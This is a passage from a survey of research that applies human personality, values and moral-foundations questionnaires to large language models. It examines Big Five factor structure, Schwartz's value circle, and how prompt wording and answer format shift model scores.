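On tests with few or no reversed items, Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between models' answers. Ten items with that average correlation give an alpha of 0.94, which looks excellent.

Now suppose bias produces all of that correlation, and five of the ten items are reversed. After the researcher flips the reversed answers, 20 of the 45 pairs of items still correlate at 0.61, but the other 25 correlate at −0.61. The average correlation falls to −0.07 and alpha to about −1.7, even though only the wording of the items has changed.

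The real data follow this pattern closely. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with how well models' answers agreed, compared with −0.41 for people. Some of the measures were choices between gambles, where swapping which option is labeled "A" is equivalent to reversing an item. So replacing self-descriptions with choices doesn't remove the problem unless researchers also balance the labels.

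### Factor analyses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Sühr and colleagues ran the first detailed factor analyses. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the BFI-2 as 100 different personas, each described in a few sentences such as "I practice yoga daily". In human answers, the items for each trait load together on a separate factor, and reversed items load in the opposite direction from ordinary ones. None of the three models' answers separated the traits cleanly. Only GPT-4's answers separated ordinary from reversed items, and only to a limited extent.

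The table gives two measures of how well the five-factor model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no items correlate, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. The ranges cover two methods, asking each item in a new conversation and asking all the items in one.

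| Respondents | Alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.20–0.39 |

People miss both thresholds too, so a model's failure to reach 0.95 isn't very informative. The gap between people and models is more informative, but the human fit figures come from the 50-item test. Also, 100 respondents are few for a 60-item questionnaire, and a small sample can worsen the fit by itself.

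GPT-4 came closest to people when Sühr and colleagues analysed one trait at a time, with an average CFI of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for people. It did worse when its answers had to form five separate traits. It also failed to reproduce the finer structure within traits, such as the division of extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy. Allowing for such divisions raised the human CFI to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to between 0.50 and 0.55.

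None of these problems showed up in alpha, which assumes that a single factor underlies the items in a scale and doesn't test whether one does. The poor fit also prevented a formal test of measurement invariance, because comparing loadings between people and models makes sense only if the factor model fits each group reasonably well.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, repeated the exercise on later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the older 44-item Big Five Inventory. They used 150 general personas, which described hobbies and daily life, and 1,000 demographic personas, which gave the age, job, income and similar details of real respondents to a British survey. The incremental fit index (IFI) in the table is similar to the CFI.

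| Respondents | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, general personas | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, general personas | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, demographic personas | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, demographic personas | Could not be estimated | Could not be estimated |

GPT-3.5 with demographic personas matched people on RMSEA even though most of its items had weak loadings. When items barely correlate, a factor model has little correlation to explain, so RMSEA can look good because the data are poor. GPT-4 with general personas had the worst RMSEA of the four models that Petrov and colleagues could estimate, but its loadings resembled human ones on every trait except neuroticism.

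GPT-4's five traits also correlated with each other much more strongly than people's do, as would be expected if its answers partly followed a single scale of social approval. When the two models were given demographic personas, their answers clustered on the socially desirable side of each trait, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism. These answers were also less accurate for the real respondents who were disagreeable, careless or anxious.

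Reversed items do not catch this distortion. A model that presents itself as calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the formulas above, its bias is zero and its trait score is low. Balanced wording can correct for a habit of agreeing, but telling a flattering self-description from an accurate one requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

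Lin reports that Peereboom and colleagues (2025) also found that factor models derived from people's answers fit AI models' answers poorly. They describe the structure behind the AI models' answers as "widely arbitrary and vastly different to humans". The GPT-4 results above don't support a claim that strong, because GPT-4's answers to the items within each trait were about as consistent with each other as people's.

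### The best evidence for the five traits

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, report the best results for the Big Five. They gave 18 models the 300-item and 44-item tests under 1,250 prompts. Each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, one of five introductions to the item and one of five wordings of the answer scale.

They then checked whether a trait's score on one test correlated with the same trait's score on the other, and how much higher that correlation was than the trait's correlations with different traits. They wanted a margin of at least 0.40.

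| Model | Post-trained? | Same trait, other test | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires, as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity.

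These results are compatible with the poor factor structure that Sühr and colleagues found, because a total over dozens of items can be accurate even if some of the items group with the wrong trait. Serapio-García and colleagues considered their data unsuitable for factor analysis, partly because the same 50 descriptions recurred throughout, but they ran an exploratory one. More than 72 per cent of items loaded on the expected factor for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with less than 45 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The longer test and the different models may also explain part of the disagreement.

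The design suggests that the results reflect the models' skill at portraying people rather than their own traits. The model's usual level, *d*, drops out of these correlations, so they depend only on how its answers vary across 50 descriptions and 25 combinations of wording. If the model infers from "I've depression and anxiety so I don't really go out a lot" that the speaker is both neurotic and introverted, that shows some understanding of people, but not whether the model itself is neurotic.

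A second experiment supports the same reading. Serapio-García and colleagues told the models to be anything from extremely low to extremely high on a trait, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative". Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points on average, out of a possible 4. Moving across almost the whole scale on request shows the range of traits a model can portray, as an actor does. The researchers call the personality "synthetic", and the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, describes models' style as able to "mimic" human traits.

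The correlations with other questionnaires don't settle whether the personality test is valid for models. Sühr and colleagues explain in their position paper that agreement between two tests is weak evidence if neither has been validated for the new population. A model that plays a diligent character on a personality test will probably play the same character on a values test.

The base models may have failed because they are bad at following an instruction to answer as somebody else. A base model could have learned that talkative people tend to be assertive and still fail the test, so its failure doesn't show that post-training created the five traits. Comparing base models with assistants therefore requires a task that both can do, such as continuing a story about a described character.

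### What newer models show

Newer models can portray people consistently. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) covers 11 models. Under persona prompts, alpha averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 depending on the trait, similar to human levels, but the scores barely predicted behaviour. When the researchers varied a grid of settings instead of the persona, GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical answers every time and its alpha fell to about zero.

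The grouping of items in newer models' answers is also much closer to the human pattern than it was in GPT-3.5's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that stand in for human respondents, including Qwen 3.5 Plus. For all four models in one analysis, "Is talkative", "Is reserved" and "Has an assertive personality" fell into the same group, while "Is depressed, blue" and "Does a thorough job" each fell into a separate group. These placements recurred in at least 99 per cent of resampled data sets.

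Standard items are an easy test, however, because psychologists chose them for falling into five groups. Lin also notes that the Big Five Inventory's items appear word for word in web text, so a model may have learned the groups from material about the test.

A broad list of adjectives is a harder test, and it is closer to how psychologists first found the Big Five. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), adjective ratings from simulated people produced a different set of five factors: introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and a "provincial" factor with words such as "folksy" and "unscholarly". Extraversion seems to have split in two, and no factor clearly matches neuroticism. Together the five factors accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in the ratings. So even a model's portrayal of people may depart from the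 Big Five when the questionnaire doesn't supply the categories.

For models that answer as themselves, the best recent evidence is the 56-model study by Meyer and colleagues, and it counts against the Big Five reappearing. However, its forward–reverse correlations show only that bias affects the answers far more than the traits do, not which factors would remain without the bias. It also includes only ten proprietary models, too few to show whether the most capable systems differ from each other along five dimensions.

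### Wrong test or missing trait?

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. Psychologists select and score a test's items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the test may not work for other groups. A college entrance exam would be a poor measure of a small child's ability, even if the child answered every question.

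The paper also objects that many studies of AI personality could hardly fail. It draws on the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a good experiment puts a theory in "grave danger". Suppose a study compares a chatbot's average scores with people's. Similar scores would suggest a human-like personality and different scores an unusual one, so neither result would count against the chatbot having a personality. A prediction that five factors will appear, with reversed items loading in the opposite direction, could well fail, and it did for most of the models above when they answered as themselves or played people badly.

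Lin shares many of these concerns but argues that when a factor structure fails, the method may be wrong rather than the trait missing. For example, Lee and colleagues (2025) added detailed scenarios with a choice of actions to the usual self-descriptions. The relations between traits then made more sense, with agreeableness strongly opposed to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Lin proposes redefining traits for machines while keeping their role in explaining behaviour. Conscientiousness might become a tendency to organise responses systematically and stick to a goal, with no reference to self-discipline.

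Research on humans supports Lin's reasoning. Researchers did not find the five factors among the Tsimane, but that did not show that the Tsimane lack personality. Similarly, a questionnaire with questions about liking parties could easily miss a real and stable difference between assistants.

But if every failure is blamed on the instrument, no result can count against the Big Five. Lin's own standard, taken from Borsboom and colleagues, is that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. By that standard, anyone who thinks a model has extraversion must say what it consists of in the model and show that altering it changes the scores. The scenario results don't show this. Even without five traits, a single dimension running from good to bad behaviour would set agreeableness against the Dark Triad.

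The two papers differ most over where research should start. Lin would start with a human trait and look for its counterpart in the model. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, but they would start with the ways models actually differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took this second approach and found five repeatable factors with no reliable link to the Big Five.

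Better measurement would help either approach. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of a test's items, so that "5" sometimes means "strongly disagree". This might separate bias from the trait without rewriting the items, but they describe it as untested. If five factors then appeared among models answering as themselves, flaws in the old questionnaires would explain much of the earlier failure to find them. If the bias disappeared and the factors still didn't appear, the Big Five would be harder to defend as a description of how models differ.

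## Do the value circle and the moral foundations reappear?

Language models usually rank values in roughly the order people do. Schwartz's circle also appears in their answers when a prompt gives them characters to play. There is much less evidence of it in assistants that answer as themselves. Researchers have hardly tested whether the moral foundations hold together in models.

### Ranking and structure

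A ranking of values gives no information about how the values correlate, though studies often treat a human-like ranking as a sign of a human-like value system. In a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each value, adding a point to every benevolence score moves benevolence up the ranking but leaves all the correlations unchanged. Shuffling the benevolence column, so that each respondent gets somebody else's score, removes benevolence's correlations with the other values without changing the ranking.

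Schwartz's circle is a claim about how values correlate, so a model could rank benevolence first and power last, as most people do, without showing the circle's conflict between them.

### Which values come out on top

The usual profile has universalism and benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar profile in 44 models, which favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement.

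Han and colleagues' test shows a model a realistic request, taken from chatbot logs, Reddit or an advice column, together with a possible reply. It then asks how similar the reply is to the model's own thoughts, rather than asking the model to describe itself in the abstract. They had about 46 people rate each reply to find out which value it measures, and correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. A reply counts towards a value if the correlation is at least 0.3. The text of a reply is a poor guide to the value it measures. When GPT-4o wrote replies meant to express a particular value, only 11 per cent matched the intended one.

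The selection is less strict than it sounds. With 520 replies and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters each, about 220 would pass the threshold by chance if no reply were related to any value. The researchers found 549. The test also assumes that a reply that attracts benevolent people would attract a benevolent model, which is part of what needs testing.

Other rankings agree less well. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most of the GPT models scored highest on stimulation, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on achievement. However, the same conversion ranks power among the average person's top three values, whereas Schwartz's own questionnaires rank it last. The models' odd profiles may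 therefore come from the conversion.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic value system, partly because the leading models' answers cluster tightly and mostly fall outside the range found across countries. But the human type closest to most of these models scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction all together, a pattern that could also come from a habit of choosing high numbers.

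Even if a model ranked values exactly as humans do, that would be weak evidence of human-like motivation, because training an assistant to be helpful would raise benevolence and lower power in the ranking anyway.

### The circle in simulated people

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) separated the two questions in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. They gave six models the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures nineteen values with three items each. A model answered all 57 items in one session, and they counted each session as one respondent. They could then test whether a model that rated power highly in a session also rated benevolence low in that session.

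They ran 300 sessions for each of five prompts:

- The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
- The names prompt added a title and surname, with surnames from five ethnic groups.
- The demographic prompt gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt used a short character sketch that the model had written earlier.
- The value anchor told the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws".

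For each model and prompt, Rozen and colleagues correlated the nineteen values across sessions and turned the correlations into a map, as Schwartz does. They then aligned it with the map from 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A result of 0 means the maps coincide. If the measure has its usual scaling, two unrelated maps of nineteen points score about 0.92 on average. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7.

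| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The basic prompt did worst, or tied for worst, in four of the six models. GPT-4's map was barely closer to the human one than a random map would be. The value anchor worked for every model, and some of the other prompts came close to it or matched it.

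The rankings changed much less than the structure. Most combinations of model and prompt, including many with poor maps, ranked the values in nearly the same order as people do, often with rank correlations above 0.8. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was again an exception. It ranked obedience to rules first (people ranked it sixteenth) and caring for the people close to you eighteenth (people ranked it first).

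With the basic prompt, repeated runs of one model hardly varied, as in the Big Five studies, so correlations across those runs mostly reflect noise. The prompt's failure therefore does not show that the models lack a value structure.

### How much of the circle did the prompt supply?

The value anchor may help produce the expected pattern, because the prompt names a value from the theory and the questionnaire then asks about that theory's values. But each prompt names only one value, and simple algebra shows what the anchor can and can't contribute.

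If the anchor raised only the named value's score, and all nineteen anchors were used equally often, any two values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06. Every pair would have the same correlation, so the values would not form a circle.

Now suppose each score falls off with distance from the anchor. If value *i* sits at angle θ<sub>i</sub> on the circle and the anchor at angle θ<sub>a</sub>, let the score be

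x<sub>i</sub> = cos(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>a</sub>)

With anchors spaced evenly around the circle, the correlation between values *i* and *j* is

r<sub>ij</sub> = cos(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

which is exactly the perfect circle from Schwartz's theory. Rozen and colleagues found this kind of wave in all their models except Gemma 2 9B. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and more distant values lower.

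The prompt supplied characters spread evenly around the circle, but the fall-off came from the model. This is evidence that the models know which values tend to go together, because a model told only that somebody loves obeying rules has to infer that the person probably doesn't crave novelty.

The fall-off may not require much knowledge of people, though. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used no respondents, human or artificial, in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They turned the text of each of the 57 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average of all 57 to remove what the items had in common. They then treated the numbers as people's ratings. The resulting correlations between values matched the human ones at 0.74, and the map was roughly circular. Tucker's congruence coefficients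 with the human map were 0.88 and 0.82 on the two axes, both below the usual threshold of 0.90.

A model could therefore get a rough circle by rating each item by how close its meaning is to the anchor. Rozen and colleagues report a closer match, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human one, but they used a different measure from Pellert and colleagues. Researchers would need to score both sets of data the same way to find out how much the models add beyond similarity in meaning.

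Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with seven models and over five million questions. Their prompts reveal more of the expected answers than the anchors do. For power, the prompt states that the model values "social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources", which nearly restates the questionnaire's power items. They used one such prompt for each of the ten values, and every model answered each of them 100 times.

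They scored structure from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model's map matches the human one exactly. All seven models scored between 71 and 88, depending partly on how the researchers mixed the ten characters into a population. Unrelated maps of ten values would score about 17, so these are strong results. The mixture with the highest average score took 53 per cent of its answers from copies of the model with no value prompt, which stood for people without a dominant value. The other 47 per cent came from characters defined by prompts, so the score doesn't measure how the unprompted model's values are organised.

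The same difficulty affects the study's results on behaviour. Yehudai and colleagues also gave the characters questionnaires and games about charity, helping and everyday habits, and compared the links between values and behaviour with those in people. The two patterns correlated at 0.78 on average for a charity game and 0.39 for a helpfulness scale. But the model read the value description before both the value questionnaire and the behaviour test, so a sentence telling it to love status will lead it both to rate power highly and to keep more money for itself.

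In one variation, the model received no such sentence, only a value questionnaire completed by a value-prompted copy of itself. The average match with human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B still reached 0.68, while Qwen3-235B dropped to 0.17. Some models can evidently infer a character from ratings alone. But the ratings came from a character with a named value, so the prompt still supplied much of the structure.

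Gemma 2's results with bare names are better evidence that a model can supply the structure on its own. The names, each "Mr." or "Ms." with a surname, don't refer to any values, yet the misfit was only 0.12 to 0.23 across both model sizes and temperatures. Gemma presumably associates the names with groups of people and the groups with values, perhaps through stereotypes. These results still concern how it represents other people. Yehudai and colleagues likewise present their work as a test of whether prompts can control a model's values, and make no claim about the values it has by default.

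### Models without a character

Two studies looked for structure without asking models to play anybody.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had twelve models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns of fixed size, a method called a Q-sort. The top and bottom columns held only eight statements each, so even a respondent who liked every statement had to choose among them. This removes the habit of agreeing that distorts ordinary questionnaires. Each model did the sort ten times at each of two temperatures.

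Thirty-five people sorted the statements, and their sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers labelled "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". They positioned each statement by its place in these three viewpoints, then looked for a similar arrangement in each model. The best match was 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they compared the distances between statements, the highest correlation was 0.18.

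These low scores are hard to interpret because the human arrangement comes from 35 different people, while each model's comes from ten runs of that one model. A model with the same priorities as humans that swapped a few statements at random in each run would score close to zero. Two of the Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so their scores couldn't be calculated. The scores also measure similarity to the human arrangement rather than to Schwartz's circle, although the statements cover all the circle's regions.

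A simpler comparison in the same study avoids the problem by correlating a model's average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints. The highest of the three correlations was typically 0.14 and never above 0.33. These low correlations are compatible with the near-human rankings above, because those compared nineteen averages, and averaging removes much of the noise in single items. Models also rank 140 statements erratically when given them all at once. Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.1's ranking so much that the old and new versions correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30, and a ranking this unstable is unlikely to correlate strongly with any human viewpoint.

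The other approach, *generative psychometrics*, scores what models write. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models open questions designed to draw out their values. One language model broke the answers into short statements, such as a wish to do well in an exam. A second model, a version of Llama 3 the researchers had trained for this task, judged which values each statement supported or opposed. The researchers then averaged these judgements to score each model on each value.

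This study suits the question because each respondent is a different model answering as itself. When the 17 models filled in ordinary questionnaires, nearly all the correlations between values were positive, and the circle did not appear even after adjusting for each model's average. When values were scored from text instead, neighbouring values tended to correlate positively and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts.

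However, the scoring model may have produced the circle. It learned from data about values, and Ye and colleagues suggest that it uses the correlations it learned between them to produce coherent scores. If it tends to score any statement that supports power as opposing universalism, the two scores will move in opposite directions whatever the tested models are like. A simple check would be to assign the statements at random to 17 imaginary models and score those. If the circle still appeared, it could not have come from differences between the real models.

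The method's results on human writing are another reason for caution. On 791 blogs, its scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established word-counting method that measures the same four broad groups of values. The researchers point out that word counting misses a lot, for instance by treating a friend's "goal" as the writer's own. Even so, with correlations this low, neither method lends much support to the other.

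Ye and colleagues also found that their scores predicted which models were safer with 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for questionnaires. The comparison favours their method, because for this test they scored the models' answers to prompts from the same collection as the safety benchmark. Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. If scores based on models' text capture something real about the models, Schwartz's ten categories may not be the best way to divide it up.

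### Average moral profiles

In people, the five moral foundations form two loose groups. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that among 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups are only 0.08 to 0.37. A model population that reproduced the human structure should show a similar pattern, allowing for cultural variation.

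Most studies of models report only average scores. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave the revised, six-foundation questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times each, and averaged the answers. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same questionnaire to compare models' profiles across cultures, but it lists fairness and liberty as scales where the questionnaire has equality and proportionality. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that a model's profile can change with the language of the questions, so it treats the profiles as a supplementary check and does not claim that they show a model's internal moral orientation.

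Persona prompts also change the profiles. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised authority and purity together, as the human grouping would suggest. Another raised loyalty and fairness, which belong to different groups, and a third lowered most of the foundations. The paper highlights these three because their effects were large and different, so they don't show which combinations are typical. Correlating the foundations across all the personas would show that, but it would again measure how the model portrays people.

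No published study appears to have properly tested the factor structure of the moral foundations across many models that answer as themselves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) considered factor analysis in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* but decided against it because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be.

The questionnaire itself is another obstacle. Its scores are plain sums of the answers, with no reversed items to cancel out a habit of choosing high numbers. Suppose such a habit accounts for a share *s* of the differences between models on every foundation and has nothing to do with their real moral concerns. A true correlation *r* then shows up as

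r′ = s + (1 − s)r

If *s* were 0.8, just below the shares that Meyer and colleagues found on a Big Five test, the Norwegian correlation between care and fairness would rise from 0.61 to 0.92, and the correlations between the two groups would rise to between 0.82 and 0.87. Models with exactly the same underlying structure as humans would then appear to have one general factor. A proper test therefore needs balanced or forced-choice items and many distinct models.

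The groups look different when researchers look inside models instead of giving them questionnaires. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 models it examined, and that fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of them.

### Do the moral scores mean anything outside the questionnaire?

In an early check, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 both the questionnaire and vignettes, which are short descriptions of wrongdoing that respondents judge one by one. They reported that each model was fairly consistent within either test, but that its abstract priorities conflicted with its judgements of concrete cases. Jung and colleagues describe the same study differently, as finding reasonable validity and low reliability. Both models are long out of date, and two are too few to settle the matter.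 *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has since used vignettes in place of the questionnaire.

Jung and colleagues ran a broader evaluation with 17 models, combining the moral foundations questionnaire with established tests of sexism and racism. They first checked whether the scores were related as they are in people. As expected, sexism correlated positively with racism (0.47), and fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). Respect for authority also correlated positively, as expected, with benevolent sexism (0.43), the view that women are pure and need men's protection.

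However, these three correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and none of them does. A single dimension could also explain all three, if some models were trained more than others to reject statements that sound prejudiced or old-fashioned.

The researchers then compared each score with behaviour on a practical task. For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that follow gender stereotypes. For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For the moral foundations, models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to stand up to an authority figure, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the relevant foundation.

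None of the tests predicted behaviour well, with correlations ranging from weakly positive to strongly negative. For both sexism and racism, the models with the least prejudiced scores tended to show more bias in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with praise for their warmth. Within model families, larger models tended to score as less racist and yet steer black and white users towards more unequal neighbourhoods.

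Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well a model recognises a loaded statement. That explanation fits items about sexism and racism better than items about purity or loyalty, because developers have less reason to train a particular answer to the latter.

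The comparison is limited because it used one task for each test and only 16 models (one of the 17 could not follow the task instructions). With so few models, a true correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable in a study of people, would be hard to distinguish from zero. The strongest negative correlations are harder to attribute to chance.

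## How much do the scores change when only the wording changes?

Reversing an answer scale or rephrasing an instruction can move a model's value scores by more than the typical difference between countries. A model's ranking of the values often changes less than the scores do. Some recent models also have steady moral views that are missed when a question is badly designed.

### Three reasons an answer changes

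Suppose an assistant rates a portrait of someone who wants to be rich 2 out of 6, and later rates it 4. The difference may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. It may come from the format, if the second prompt listed the options in reverse. Or the second prompt may have given the assistant a reason to answer differently, for example by putting it in charge of a struggling company's finances.

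A motivation should stay the same when the only changes are irrelevant to the question, so a score that changes with the layout of the page is poor evidence of one. Random variation is less of a problem, because asking the question many times reveals the average score. A change made for a reason may even be evidence of a motivation. For example, a doctor who cares about her patients will be blunt with one and gentle with another.

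Translating a question can change its format or its context. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put World Values Survey questions to models in eight languages. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to that country's in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. For China, the average match rose from 0.81 in English to 0.84 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect match. A prompt in Chinese is evidence about who is asking, so this shift isn't simply noise. However, the models gave a percentage for each option, much like a poll forecast, so their answers may reflect learned information about Chinese opinion.

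### Format effects and differences between countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether the models' cultural values are stable, whether a few values predict the rest, and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country.

The stability test used 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. It varied whether the scale ran upwards or downwards, and whether the answer had to be the number of the chosen option or its full text. After the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts between formats were often larger than the standard deviation between the averages of 15 countries, which was 0.114.

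The typical difference between countries is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, where one step is 0.33. A shift of that size is enough to undermine a claim that a model answers more like Japan than Brazil, but it doesn't necessarily turn agreement into disagreement.

A less direct test gave larger shifts. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, and the models said which version they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before the rating moved their average preference on long-term versus short-term orientation by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved their preference on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) by only 0.015. Giving reasons may change a judgement as well as its presentation, so some of this could be a real effect of thinking. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales, a purer change of format, had effects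 below 0.09.

To test whether results on a few cultural dimensions extrapolate to the rest, Khan and colleagues had the models answer as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, then by smaller sets of them. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. The human data gave much the same result, which is a reason not to generalise from a few dimensions for either people or models.

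The models did worse on steering. When they were told to answer as people from 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt cut this ratio to 1.94. But country averages lie close together because they pool many people, and an individual citizen who had to tick one box per question would also be some distance from them.

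### Splitting the variation into parts

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated chance from wording. They gave 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. To measure sampling noise, they repeated one prompt ten times. To measure wording noise, they used 30 versions of the instruction, which varied the tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person"). They then compared both with the spread between models:

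noise-to-signal ratio = (σ<sub>sampling</sub> + σ<sub>wording</sub>) / σ<sub>between models</sub>

Each σ is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, so in those pairs the noise was larger than the differences the survey was supposed to detect.

Nguyen and Ahmad publish the figures for each pair but no overall shares. The averages below come from those figures, scaled so that the spread between models equals 1.

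| Model | Sampling noise | Wording noise | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.68 | 4 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.02 | 0.65 | 9 of 10 |
| All 12 models | 0.50 | 0.47 | 49 of 117 |

Sampling and wording each produce about half as much spread as the differences between models. If the three sources are independent, their variances add, so for a pair with these average values, 68 per cent of the variance would come from differences between models, 17 per cent from sampling and 15 per cent from wording. The ratio looks worse because it adds the standard deviations for sampling and wording, which gives 0.97, whereas the usual formula for independent errors, √(0.50² + 0.47²), gives 0.69.

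Claude's sampling variation was zero because the test settings allowed no randomness. The effect of wording on its answers looks large or small depending on the statistic. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude gave a different number on 25 of 29 rewordings than it gave on the first version, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

All 30 instructions told the model that it was a human being, so the study measures noise in how models portray people. Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring a model's own ranking by having models sort 140 moral statements. They found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.30 between sorts made under differently worded prompts. Chance explains part of this disagreement but not all of it, because GPT-5.1's repeated sorts under an identical prompt correlated at only 0.47, even at a temperature of 0.

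### Yes-or-no questions in frontier models

Some changes of layout affect larger models less. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were sensitive to the order of the options, while those with 70 billion or more were robust.

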